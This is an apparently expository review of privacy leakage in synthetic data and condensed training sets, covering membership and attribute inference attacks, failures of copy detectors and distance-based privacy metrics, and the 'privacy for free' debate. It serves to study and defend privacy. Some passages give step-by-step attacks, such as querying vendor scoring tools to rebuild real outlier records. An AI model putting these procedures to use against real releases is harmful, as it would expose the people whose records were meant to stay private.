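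*When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a membership attack, which tries to determine whether a person's record was in the original data. The attack writes the target's record as a string and finds the synthetic row with the smallest edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The closer the match, the more likely the person was in the original data. The attacker needs only the released synthetic data and the target's record.

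Ward and colleagues first tested models that read real rows in their prompt and continue the table. They used 35 public datasets with 32, 64 or 128 example rows, for a total of 315 runs per model.

| Model | AUC, all runs | AUC, 20 worst runs | Members found with no false accusation, 20 worst runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 97% | 64% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 58% | 97% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 60% | 1% |

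With so few rows per run, the 20 highest of 315 scores would average about 60% by luck alone, so the worst runs don't show anything unusual about GPT-4o-mini, but luck cannot explain 97%. On one baseball dataset, the attack identified every row in TabPFN-v2's prompt without error, while attacks that compared columns missed the leak. All three models are well behind those of late 2026. Ward and colleagues think that larger models leak more, but their evidence is weak because they tested only three models, two of undisclosed size.

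Models trained further on the whole table leaked less. Among them, RealTabFormer leaked the most, even though its training includes a safeguard that stops its rows from coming too close to real ones, measured by column. The attack's AUC against it was 59% to 70% on five datasets. The attack did no better than guessing against CTGAN and TVAE (a variational autoencoder), neither of which generates strings. The leak grew with the length of the digit strings and the size of the release. On one dataset, publishing ten times as many synthetic rows raised the AUC by up to 20 percentage points.

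The researchers proposed two defences. Changing digits at random after generation weakened the attack but damaged the data. The better defence raises the probability of less likely digits relative to the most likely one during generation, so the model completes memorised strings less often. It cut the attack's AUC from as much as 79% to 55% and hardly changed the data's overall statistics. However, the researchers had adjusted the defence's setting until this particular attack failed, and they did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. A differentially private generator with an epsilon of 10 also defeated the attack, but classifiers trained on its data did no better than guessing.

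### Traces in synthetic prose

Free text gives an attacker less to match, because a model can express the same fact in many ways. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic text still leaks information about its training data. They trained Mistral-7B, a language model, further on about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. They prepared 1,000 canaries (texts made to test for leaks) and put a random half into the training data, each repeated 12 times. The model then wrote as many new texts as there were originals.

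The attacker sees only the synthetic text. The strongest attack counts how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs in it, estimates the canary's probability from those counts, and compares this with the same estimate for text from shadow models. The AUC reached 74% for reviews and 68% for news. An attacker who could query the model reached an AUC of 91% or more. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times more often to be as detectable from the text as from the model.

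An attacker with access to the model most easily detects the strangest canaries, ideally random strings of words. An attacker who sees only the synthetic text can barely detect such strings, because the model has stored them but is unlikely to write them when asked for a film review. Ordinary sentences are easier to detect this way. On reviews, 50-word canaries were easiest to detect when the first 30 words came from a real review and the rest were surprising. The AUC was 76% for these canaries, against 67% for ones that were surprising throughout. The familiar opening probably makes the model more likely to produce the stored ending. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the attack found 7% of these mixed canaries and 10% of wholly ordinary ones.

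An audit that plants only bizarre canaries will therefore underestimate how much the published text reveals. The repetition also matters, because few people's records occur 12 times in a dataset, although a long-term patient's notes may repeat the same phrases for years.

### Why deleting the copies is not enough

Comparing each synthetic record with the originals and deleting any that are too similar removes the worst cases, but only if the comparison detects them. Scardace and colleagues deliberately trained a generator to memorise brain scans and had three experts label 8,780 pairs of real and synthetic images. They ran copy detectors on these pairs, both perfectly aligned and after flips, slight rotations and changes of contrast.

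| Detector | Exact copies found, aligned | Exact copies found, after small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 84% | 2% |
| Structural similarity, a standard image comparison | 78% | 0% |
| Dar and colleagues' method | 2% | 1% |
| Scardace and colleagues' own method | 69% | 58% |

Dar and colleagues' detector had found 81% to 100% of copies in their own tests, so a detector that works on one collection of scans may fail on another. After small changes, even the best method in the table missed two in five exact copies, though it labelled many of these as near-duplicates, which a cautious publisher would also delete.

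Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture largely intact but with some parts changed. Comparing whole images misses these partial copies. They still appeared in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that removing duplicates reduces extraction, but a model can still store a picture that occurs only once.

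Some leaks involve no copying. Almost no eight-word sequences from the canaries appeared in the synthetic reviews, whether or not the canaries had been in the training data. The attack relied on small shifts in how often word pairs occurred, which a filter cannot remove by deleting individual texts.

Filtering can also create a leak, because the filter uses the real records. If a publisher deletes every synthetic patient who resembles a real one, an attacker who can draw enough samples may notice that the generator never produces anyone like a particular real patient. Filtering against the originals also breaks the guarantee of a differentially private generator, because the post-processing rule does not cover a step that uses the private data again.

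Finally, filtering out copies removes the records that users may need most. Dombrowski and Kainz's generators mostly either left out rare features or reproduced them as part of a copied image. Deleting the copies would therefore leave few examples of the rare findings the hospital hoped to share.

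## What condensed training sets reveal

Diffusion models and language models copy records partly because they have room to store them. A condensed training set seems to leave much less room. It may have 100 images in place of 50,000, and many of them look like coloured static. In 2022 Dong and colleagues argued that condensation, a technique for saving computing time, therefore also provides "privacy for free". Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In a reply that year, Carlini and colleagues disputed the paper's experiments, its theory and its claim that the privacy is free.

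### The claim

The theory covers distribution matching, which makes the average features of the condensed and the real images agree. If the network is linear, the result for one class has an exact formula:

$$s_i = s'_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} s'_j+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

Here $s'_i$ is the starting image for the optimisation, $s_i$ is the finished condensed image, $m$ is the number of condensed images and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the real images. The optimisation shifts every starting image by the real average minus the starting average. Suppose three starting images have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at some pixel, and the real images average 0.46 there. The starting average is 0.5, so each value drops by 0.04, to 0.16, 0.46 and 0.76. The real images affect these values only through their average, and removing one of 5,000 real images would change that average by at most 0.0002.

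Dong and colleagues bounded what a model trained on condensed images can reveal. Removing one of the $n$ real images changes each of the $m$ condensed images by an amount of order $1/n$, so the total effect on training is of order $m/n$. With 50 condensed images made from 5,000 real ones, that ratio is 1%. The bound does not specify its constant, so it gives no numerical epsilon. It also applies only to real images that were not used as starting images, and it assumes that the trained model's weights follow a particular probability distribution.

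To test whether condensed data reveals which photographs it was made from, researchers split CIFAR-10 in half, condensed one half, trained a model on the result and used two attacks to try to identify the photographs in that half. One attack labelled a photograph a member if the model's error on it was low. A stronger one, LiRA, trained up to 256 shadow models and compared the model's confidence in each photograph with the confidence typical when the photograph is in the data and when it is not. When the condensation started from random noise, both attacks did about as well as guessing. The simpler attack had an advantage of 1.06%, with a margin of 1.20 points.

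The condensed images were also useful for training. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, models trained on a condensed set 1% of the original size reached 85% accuracy. Models trained on the same number of images from two differentially private generators with an epsilon of 10 reached 52% to 53%. The generators' epsilon was proven, but Dong and colleagues estimated the condensed set's epsilon from an attack, and Carlini and colleagues reject such an estimate as a measure of protection.

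When condensation started from real photographs, however, Dong and colleagues themselves reported that the simple attack could tell which photographs had served as starting images, with an advantage of 64% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on FashionMNIST. The claim of free privacy therefore applied only to condensation from noise, although condensation usually starts from real photographs.

### The reply

To show that condensation helps, Dong and colleagues compared it with the crude alternative of publishing a random 1% of the real photographs and training on those. They measured an attack advantage of 92.8% for this baseline, while Carlini and colleagues measured 1.6% for the same procedure. The results differ because the two teams tested different photographs.

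| Training set | Photographs tested | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random real photographs | those kept, and as many others | 92.8% |
| Condensed, starting from noise | the whole dataset | 1.06% |
| Random real photographs, Carlini and colleagues' rerun | the whole dataset | 1.6% |

If a publisher keeps 500 of 25,000 member photographs, the other 24,500 do not affect the model. An attacker can therefore do no better than identify all 500 and label every other photograph a non-member. This yields an advantage of 2%, the ceiling that Carlini and colleagues give. An advantage of 92.8% on the 500 becomes about 1.9% over all 25,000 members, close to the 1.6% they measured. Condensation's 1.06% is statistically indistinguishable from that 1.6%.

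In the rerun, publishing 500 real photographs scored just as well on Dong and colleagues' average as condensing from noise, so that average could not have revealed an exposure if there had been one. This does not show that condensation from noise exposes anyone.

Carlini and colleagues also questioned whether condensation protects privacy without reducing accuracy. Models trained on the condensed set reached 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best models trained on all the photographs exceeded 96%. They compared this with DP-SGD, which trains a model on the real data but limits each record's influence on every update and adds random noise. With the same small network and an epsilon of 8, DP-SGD reached 61%. Earlier published work had reached 64% and 66% with an epsilon of 2, a setting at which no attack can identify more than about 0.75% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack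 advantage was 2.8% against the DP-SGD network with an epsilon of 8 and 1.06% against condensation, a difference Carlini and colleagues treat as within the margin of error.

DP-SGD therefore gave slightly better accuracy along with a proof of privacy. But it produces a model, and a hospital that wants outsiders to train their own models needs to release data. The comparison is thus a weaker argument against using condensation to share data than against using it to train one private model.

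The reply to the theory is based on its formula, which shifts the starting images so that their average matches that of the real photographs. If the starting images are a random sample of the real photographs, their average is already close, so the shift is tiny and the "condensed" images are practically the real photographs. If they are noise, the output is the same noise with a different average. Neither set could train a noticeably better model than its own starting images. The procedure in the theorem therefore condenses nothing, and its privacy comes from barely using the data. Dong and colleagues argue that the result extends to non-linear networks, where they found that the two averages still match. But even when the averages match, the condensed images can contain traces of particular photographs.

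Much of the rest of the privacy argument depends on the assumption about the trained model's weights. Carlini and colleagues point out that this assumption treats training as a standard differentially private procedure, with an epsilon of twice the range of the loss. Under that assumption, a model trained directly on the private photographs would also be differentially private, without condensation.

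In a test on a class with only one or two photographs, the attacker succeeded every time. The condensed images started from random noise, so the leak came from matching them to the real data. A hospital's rarest diagnoses have class sizes somewhere between that and 5,000.

### What the starting images give away

Zhao and Zhang tested condensation under harder conditions, using their 500 mislabelled canaries and 32 shadow models. They argue that low-accuracy models give misleading results, so they condensed CIFAR-10 to 1,000 images per class, a fifth of its original size, to get models with about 80% accuracy. The attacker could query only the final model, a ResNet-18 trained on the condensed images.

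The experiments used three kinds of starting image: the private photographs, noise, and public photographs of the same ten kinds of object. The last column gives the share of canaries that the attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Starting images | Accuracy | Canaries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | private photographs | 84.3% | 18.02% |
| Distribution matching | public photographs | 75.0% | 0.18% |
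| Distribution matching | noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Gradient matching | private photographs | 84.4% | 17.74% |
| Trajectory matching | private photographs | 81.8% | 1.51% |
| Trajectory matching | public photographs | 80.4% | 0.18% |
| DP-SGD on the real data | none | 83.3% | 0.40% |

The 18.02% is an average over two groups. For distribution matching, the attack found 88.89% of the canaries that had served as starting images and 0.16% of those that had not. About 10,000 of the 50,000 private photographs were starting images, and 89% of a fifth is 18%. Among the other canaries, 0.16% is about ten detections in about 6,400 trials, and chance alone would produce six.

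The second figure partly supports Dong and colleagues. In a large class, a photograph that the publisher did not use as a starting image left almost no trace in the model, even when it was given a wrong label to make it memorable. The first figure shows how little the optimisation changes the starting images, which follows from the size of the condensed set. In the linear formula, each image moves by the difference between the average of the starting images and the class average. With ten random photographs, that difference is typically about a third of the spread between photographs, but with 1,000 it is only about 3%. Dong and colleagues used the same effect to explain why larger condensed sets look more like real photographs. A publisher who enlarges the condensed set to improve accuracy therefore also releases images that are closer to the original photographs.

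Starting from other images removes most of this risk but lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the method. Distribution matching lost 9 to 12 points, while trajectory matching lost 1.4 points with public photographs. Gradient matching gave no usable result with either noise or public photographs. A hospital would also need suitable public images. Zhao and Zhang's public images closely matched the private ones because they came from CINIC-10, which extends CIFAR-10 with shrunken photographs from the large ImageNet collection.

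### A low score on images anyone can recognise

When Zhao and Zhang started trajectory matching from private photographs, the condensed images were nearly identical to the originals, although the method looks much safer in the table even with this starting point. Their attack missed the resemblance because it measured only how the trained model responded to the originals. Trajectory matching copies the early and middle stages of training, before a network has memorised odd cases such as mislabelled pictures. The trained model strongly memorised the condensed version of a canary but responded to the original as it would to a new picture, so the attack did not detect the canary.

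Someone who receives the condensed set can inspect the images directly instead of going through the model. The 1.51% figure therefore applies to an organisation that trains on the condensed images in private and releases only the model, not to one that publishes the images.

In DATM, a later form of trajectory matching, the choice of starting images can affect the attack's success rate. The attack found 36% of the canaries that DATM had used as starting images, but only 1.29% of canaries overall. This implies that only about 3% of the canaries were starting images, compared with 20% for distribution matching. One possible reason is that DATM tends not to select photographs whose labels look wrong. If so, planting mislabelled canaries is a weak test of DATM's privacy.

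Zhao and Zhang conclude that DP-SGD offers the best balance. It exposed 0.40% of the canaries, slightly more than the 0.18% for trajectory matching from public photographs, but its model was 3 percentage points more accurate and took about a hundredth of the computing time. They tuned their DP-SGD runs for accuracy, and a second run that reached 90.4% accuracy exposed 9.31% of the canaries, so DP-SGD doesn't guarantee strong privacy when the noise is small.

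### The Information Revelation Attack

An outsider with a published condensed set can train as many models on it as they like. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-stage attack that relies on this. The Information Revelation Attack assumes that the attacker has the condensed set and some auxiliary data, but no access to the publisher's model.

1. Architecture inference works out how the publisher made the set. The attacker condenses auxiliary data with five algorithms and four types of network, trains a model on each result and records how its error falls during training. These curves differ enough that a classifier can name the right combination out of 20 more than 75% of the time in most tests, against 5% by chance.
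2. Membership inference starts by training a local model on the published set. The attacker feeds auxiliary images through this model, records the output of every layer, and trains a second network to separate members from non-members using those outputs.
3. Model inversion trains a diffusion model on the auxiliary data. The local model steers it towards images that it recognises as, for example, a truck.

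Chen and colleagues report very high membership scores on CIFAR-10. The table shows three trajectory-matching algorithms that condensed the photographs with a ResNet-18 network.

| Algorithm | Images per class | Accuracy of the local model | AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 100 | 54.6% | 77% | 3.2% |
| MTT | 1,000 | 64.3% | 89% | 19.9% |
| DATM | 100 | 76.4% | 97% | 76.0% |
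| DATM | 1,000 | 82.5% | 97% | 72.7% |
| SelMatch | 100 | 78.2% | 95% | 45.7% |
| SelMatch | 1,000 | 83.2% | 98% | 74.8% |

The attack generally did better when the condensed set trained a better model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to trajectory matching. A good condensed set leads the local model through nearly the same weights as the publisher's model, which had overfitted the real photographs. The attacker can then inspect the local model's internals as if they were the publisher's. The researchers doubt that a condensed set can be high-quality without giving up privacy.

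Every local model in the experiments was a ResNet-18, regardless of which network the first stage had identified. The results therefore don't show that the first stage helped the other two stages.

### Where the members came from

The membership scores depend on which images Chen and colleagues labelled as members. They condensed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs and put the remaining 20% into the auxiliary data as member samples. Those remaining photographs were never condensed, so they cannot have influenced the condensed set, and a network that learns to label them as members is learning something other than that influence.

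The attack may be learning where an image came from. The auxiliary dataset for CIFAR-10 was CINIC-10, so it is the likely source of the non-members. The two collections show the same kinds of objects, but most of CINIC-10 consists of ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's size. If the members were CIFAR-10 photographs and the non-members were shrunken ImageNet photographs, the attack could score highly by recognising the style of each collection.

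If the non-members had instead been ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from the test set, the held-out photographs would have resembled them in every respect, and neither group would have influenced the condensed set. No attack could have separated them, and the AUC would have been about 50%. An AUC of 98% therefore suggests that the two groups were different kinds of image. The description of the split could be a mistake, and the members might really be photographs that the publisher had condensed. Some of the score could then reflect real leakage, but a difference in source could still inflate it.

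Other results also point towards image source as the explanation. DATM condensed 40,000 photographs into 1,000 images, 100 per class. Even if every condensed image had started from a real photograph, at most 2.5% of the members could have been starting images, yet the attack found 76%. The score also barely changed when the set was ten times larger and could have included ten times as many starting images. Zhao and Zhang's attacker could run the whole release process on nearly the same data, but found only 0.24% of the canaries that had not been DATM's starting images.

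The attack relied heavily on the local model's hidden layers. When Chen and colleagues removed them and kept only the model's final output, the AUC for SelMatch with 100 images per class fell from 94% to 71%, and the share of members found fell from 53.1% to 3.3%. They take this as evidence that full access to the local model greatly helps the attacker. But earlier theoretical work, cited by Dong and colleagues, found that access to a model's weights adds nothing to membership inference. Hidden layers respond strongly to texture and sharpness, which can easily differ between shrunken photographs from two collections, so the attack may be detecting which collection an image came from rather than whether it was a member. The rise with quality also fits this explanation, since a better local model has more precise features for telling the collections apart.

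A control using the 20% of photographs that Chen and colleagues held out would settle the matter. These photographs are ideal non-members because they come from the same collection as the condensed ones and differ only in that they were never used.

In the third stage, Chen and colleagues define inversion as producing images within a set distance of real training images, but their main score counts a generated image as recovered if a classifier trained on the real data puts it in the intended class. Up to 95% of the images met this test. A convincing picture of any truck would count, even if it resembled no truck in the private data. Adding the local model's classification as guidance raised the score from 47% to 91%, as expected when the score depends on classifiers recognising the images. They also report the distance from each generated image to the closest real one, based on a network's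 representations of the images. This distance halved with guidance, but typical trucks are close to many real trucks by that measure. The diffusion model had also been trained on auxiliary data that included CIFAR-10 photographs. The experiment shows that an attacker can learn what each class looks like, which is what a condensed set is meant to convey.

### How far the two studies conflict

For DATM with 1,000 images per class, Zhao and Zhang identified 1.29% of their canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while Chen and colleagues report identifying 71% to 78% of members. Zhao and Zhang's canaries were deliberately memorable pictures, so their figure should be higher if both tests measured the same thing.

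Part of the gap arises because Zhao and Zhang's attacker could only query a finished model, while Chen and colleagues' attacker held the condensed set and could look inside any model trained on it. When Chen and colleagues' attacker did not use the hidden layers, its result for SelMatch was 3.3%, which is of the same order as Zhao and Zhang's results for trajectory matching, although the algorithm and the size of the set differ. Most of the remaining gap depends on what the attack detected through the hidden layers, which is uncertain because of how the images were chosen.

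Zhao and Zhang's design tests membership more reliably because it uses the same canaries as members and non-members, including them in the data for some shadow models and leaving them out for others. However, their figures understate the risk of publishing the condensed images themselves, as the near-identical pictures from trajectory matching demonstrate. Chen and colleagues are right that publishing a condensed set gives every recipient the means to build shadow models, and a corrected version of their test would be valuable.

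### Labels that carry more than a class

A condensed set has labels as well as images. Many recent methods use soft labels, which replace a plain answer such as "cat" with a probability for every class. A network called the teacher, trained on the real data, supplies these probabilities. It gives each class a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

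If the scores for cat, dog and truck are 6, 4 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 88%, 12% and under 1%. A temperature of 10 gives 41%, 34% and 25%, which makes the smaller scores much more visible to a model trained on the labels. A temperature close to zero gives 100% for cat and hides the other scores.

Soft labels describe the teacher, which may have memorised data about people who are not in the released set. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether soft labels can pass on such memorised data. They trained teachers on inputs with random labels, which could only be learned by memorising them. They then trained a second network, the student, on the teacher's soft labels for some of those inputs and tested it on the others.

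The leak is simplest to see in a linear teacher with two classes and 1,600 weights. The teacher's raw score for an input is a weighted sum of the input's values, so each released score gives an equation with 1,600 unknowns. If the teacher has memorised about 2,000 random labels and the publisher releases 80% of the inputs with their scores, that gives about 1,600 equations, just enough to solve for every weight. The student then has an exact copy of the teacher and can reproduce the memorised labels of the 400 inputs that the publisher kept back. In the experiments, the student got at least 99% of the withheld labels right once the teacher had memorised more than about 2,000 labels. With fewer equations, it still did better than guessing.

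More complex networks leaked too. Behrens and Zdeborová trained GPT-2, an early language model, to match 6,000 random strings of numbers to 1,000 random classes. They gave student models soft labels for some of the strings and tested them on the classes of the rest, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Share of the list released | Correct on the strings kept back |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
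| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

In another test, the teacher had memorised some sums in modular arithmetic but had not yet learned the rule. At a temperature of 10, students given enough soft labels correctly answered every memorised sum that had been withheld from them, but did poorly on sums the teacher had never seen. The students had picked up the teacher's memory of particular examples. At a temperature of 0.1, their results no longer depended on the teacher.

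In a hospital's data, the input might be a patient's test results and the label her diagnosis. Even if the hospital had left her out of the release, someone who knows her test results could train a model on the released soft labels and use it to infer her diagnosis, an attack known as attribute inference. The experiments were quite different from this case. They used invented data, small models and unaltered inputs instead of condensed ones, and most of the teachers had nothing to learn except the labels they memorised. A teacher that has learned mostly general patterns may pass on fewer facts about individuals.

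Zhao and Zhang also tested data-free knowledge distillation on photographs. In this method, a generator invents images and a student model learns from a teacher model's responses to them. The student never saw a private photograph, but the attack still found 43% of the canaries. One invented image looked nothing like a canary, yet the teacher's scores for the two were almost perfectly correlated. The student had learned part of what the teacher memorized about a photograph from an image that a human reviewer would have judged harmless.

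Keeping only the few largest probabilities in each label might reduce the leak. In Behrens and Zdeborová's tests, deleting the smallest values made students worse at recovering what the teacher had memorised. Those values also help students learn from few examples, so deleting them may make students less accurate.

### Condensed patient data

Health researchers adopted condensation early because hospitals have large files that they are not allowed to share. In *Dataset Distillation for Medical Dataset Sharing*, Li, Ogawa and colleagues (2022) condensed COVID-19 chest X-rays so that hospitals could exchange a few images instead of thousands, and called the results "anonymized". The review *Dataset Distillation* (2023) also describes such condensed medical sets as "anonymous". According to *MedForge* (2025), which proposes building medical AI models the way programmers build open-source software,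 distribution matching blurs the distinctive features of scans and so reduces the leakage of patient information.

Blurring is weak evidence of anonymity. It may stop a colleague from recognising a patient's scan, but the invented images in Zhao and Zhang's test leaked information without resembling the originals. Whether condensed scans stay blurred also depends on the method, the number of images and the starting point. According to the review, Li and colleagues combined a form of trajectory matching with learned labels. When Zhao and Zhang started trajectory matching from private photographs, it produced near-identical pictures, and learned labels could also leak information. A hospital that starts from its own patients' X-rays and condenses them lightly could publish images close to the originals.

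*Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* takes a more careful approach and condenses tables of patient records instead of images. The researchers first train a reference model on the real patients. They then generate random artificial patients and adjust them until the model's predictions for them match both their assigned diagnoses and its average predictions for real patients. Starting from random patients instead of real records removes the largest known leak.

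The condensed records worked well for training models. Portsmouth's hospitals had data on 38,717 emergency patients. A model trained on 200 artificial patients predicted which patients had COVID-19 with an AUC of 89.4%, compared with 90.1% for one trained on the real records. Models trained on condensed data from one hospital group often did better on another group's patients than models trained on the real data.

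The evidence on privacy is weaker. The paper reports an epsilon between about 0.5 and 3.8, but the researchers add noise only when they adjust the artificial patients. They describe no noise for the reference model, which was trained on every real patient in the training data and guides every adjustment. The reported epsilon may therefore not cover what that model memorised.

Their membership attack measured how far each real patient was from the five nearest artificial ones, and did little better than guessing. They reported the share of members found at a false positive rate of 10%, averaged over all patients, which is a poor test of privacy for the people most at risk. One of the six datasets was used to predict from blood proteins who would develop myeloma, a blood cancer, and 98 of the roughly 37,000 people in its training data went on to develop it. Suppose an attack identified all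 98 and guessed about everyone else. The share of members found would rise only from 10% to 10.24%, which would still look like chance.

The best condensed set for this task had 500 artificial myeloma patients, about five for each real one. The usual argument is that condensation protects people by blending many patients into each artificial record, but this argument is weakest for a group this small.

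## Why common privacy tests miss leakage

The membership test on the condensed patient records measured how close each patient's record was to the nearest artificial records and averaged the result over all patients. Many organisations test synthetic data in a similar way before releasing it. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) looked at 12 companies that sell software for generating synthetic data. Almost all advertised that their products complied with privacy law, and all 12 relied on comparing synthetic records with real ones. Five offered no differential privacy. Ganev was working for one of the 12 companies when he did the research.

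### Measuring the distance to real people

The tester needs the records that trained the generator and a holdout set, meaning real records from the same population that the generator never saw. Three scores are common:

- Distance to closest record is how far each synthetic record is from the most similar training record.
- The nearest-neighbour distance ratio divides that distance by the distance to the second most similar training record. A low ratio means that a synthetic record resembles one real person and nobody else, so the score is meant to protect outliers.
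- Identical match share counts the synthetic records that exactly match a training record.

The tester then calculates the same scores for the holdout records, as if they were synthetic, and compares the two sets. For the distance and the ratio, testers usually compare the 5th percentile, the value that the lowest 5% of scores fall below. The release passes if its records are no closer to the training records than the holdout records are. The reasoning is that people outside the training data also resemble people in it, so synthetic records that are no closer to the training records than theirs are probably not copies.

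These tests are popular because they take little compute. In Scassola and colleagues' comparison, the distance test took under 0.2 seconds and needed no extra generators, unlike shadow modelling. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a company that releases new synthetic data every week from billions of records and would lose customers if it had to train hundreds of extra generators before each release.

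### A release that passes and exposes a patient

Suppose a clinic trains a generator on three patients and holds out three others. The distance between two records is the number of columns in which they differ.

| Record | Sex | Age | Home | Job | Born in | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, training | woman | 30s | north | nurse | UK | – | – | – |
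| B, training | man | 40s | south | driver | UK | – | – | – |
| C, training | woman | 60s | south | teacher | Malta | – | – | – |
| D, holdout | woman | 30s | south | nurse | UK | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| E, holdout | man | 40s | north | clerk | UK | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| F, holdout | man | 60s | south | driver | UK | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| G, synthetic | woman | 40s | north | driver | UK | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| H, synthetic | man | 30s | south | nurse | UK | 2 | 2 | 4 |
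| I, synthetic | man | 30s | north | driver | Malta | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With so few records, the 5th percentile is the lowest score. The lowest distance is 1 for the holdout records and 2 for the synthetic ones. The lowest ratio is 1/3 for the holdout records (D and F) and 1 for the synthetic ones, because each synthetic record is equally far from its two closest training records. Neither group contains an exact match, so the release passes all three tests.

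Many generators can only output values that occur in their training data. An attacker who knows that C is the only person in town born in Malta can conclude from "Malta" in record I that the clinic used her data, because the word could not have appeared otherwise. The distance test misses this because record I differs from C's record in four of five columns and is closer to A's and B's.

Yao and colleagues found the same leak in practice. Only one person in the Adult census data has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When the researchers included this person in the training data, 92% of CTGAN's synthetic datasets contained that value, compared with none when they left the person out. Every one of these datasets passed all three tests. A rule against unique values would miss unique combinations of common values, such as that of the widowed fisherman whose record changes a count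 from zero to one.

### How the scores compare with real attacks

Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets by combining three generators (a Bayesian network, CTGAN and one that draws each column independently) with three source datasets (Adult, UK census records and a Portuguese bank's marketing records). In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed all three privacy tests. In most combinations, a shadow attack on the 100 most isolated people still had an AUC of at least 60% for a significant share of them.

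The few failures were no more informative. With the Bayesian network and the census data, 12% of the datasets failed, but excluding them did not change how well the attack did. On Adult, the average distance to the closest record did not correlate with the attack's success, and no dataset failed at any threshold between the lowest value and the 10th percentile.

Diffusion models gave the same result. All the datasets generated by TabDDPM and by ClavaDDPM, a version for linked tables, passed the distance test. But in the rerun of the winning MIDST attacks, an attacker with access to the generator identified more than 20% of the members in every TabDDPM experiment without wrongly flagging any non-members.

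Scassola and colleagues found that the distance test detected a risk in 3 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator. The shadow attack on the most isolated person detected a risk in 19 of the 21 combinations they had the resources to test.

*Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data* (Fantino, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) was more favourable to distance-based scores. The researchers trained four generators on three datasets, with 30 random splits of each, and the scores generally rose with the success of membership attacks. Mixup, which blends pairs of real records, had the worst scores and was the most vulnerable to attack, with an AUC of up to 80%. The other three generators stayed below 60%. However, the researchers averaged the results of four attacks over all records and did not use shadow modelling. Some of the attacks also used the distance to the nearest synthetic record, so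 they would be expected to agree with distance-based scores. The study mainly shows that the scores can identify a generator that nearly copies its data.

They can also raise false alarms. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the scores suggested a high risk for TVAE, although the attacks did barely better than guessing. TVAE had reproduced only part of the data, so its records crowded around some of the real ones. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021), which recommends measuring distances, also warns that an exact match does not necessarily mean a high risk if few combinations of values are possible. In a table of sex, age band and region, almost every synthetic row will match someone.

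Distance scores both miss leaks and raise false alarms because they don't measure how the release would change without a given person's data, and a person's exposure depends on that change. As *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out, a synthetic record that closely resembles a real one is harmless if the generator would have produced it without the real one.

### When the test results leak

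Some vendors let customers run the tests and see the scores, which can reveal more than the synthetic data does. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe an attacker who runs the test on a synthetic dataset to count exact matches with the training data, then adds the target's record and runs it again. If the number of matches goes up, the target was in the training data. This attack takes two queries and under a second, and is always right. An attacker who is missing one field of the target's record can try each possible value and see which produces a match.

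A longer attack rebuilds whole records. The attacker generates a lot of synthetic data and picks a record from a sparsely populated region. Because the tool reports only summary scores, the attacker submits this record with 100 copies of a common one whose distance to the nearest real record is already known, and uses the result to calculate the single record's distance. The attacker then changes one column at a time until the distance reaches zero, which means the record is an exact copy of a real one. Across five generators and five datasets, the attack recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data.

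Differential privacy in the generator did not stop the attack. Even with an epsilon of 0.1, the attack recovered more than 95% of the outliers in the smaller version of Adult, because the scores came directly from the real records without added noise. The attack needs repeated access to the generator and the scores. With one synthetic dataset and one set of scores, it found 8% to 17% of the outliers in the smaller version of Adult, and most of its guesses were wrong. It found none in the larger datasets. Publishing a single dataset with its test results is therefore much less dangerous than giving customers a tool that scores any data they upload.

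### How an average hides the people most at risk

Distance tests use the 5th percentile, so they can miss a leak that affects less than 5% of the synthetic records. Ganev and De Cristofaro built a dataset that contained a near copy of every outlier in the training data, then added one common record many thousands of times, and the dataset passed all three tests.

Replacing distance tests with a membership attack does not solve this problem if the tester averages the attack's results. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an attack that fully exposes a tenth of people and guesses about the rest. Suppose a tester runs it on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

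| Group | Members identified | Non-members accused | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tenth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | infinite |
| Everyone else | 4,500 of 9,000 | 4,500 of 9,000 | 1 |
| Overall | 5,500 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 1.22 |

The natural logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.2. If a publisher reported this as an epsilon of 0.2, the release would appear to have very strong protection, even though an attacker could be certain about 2,000 people.

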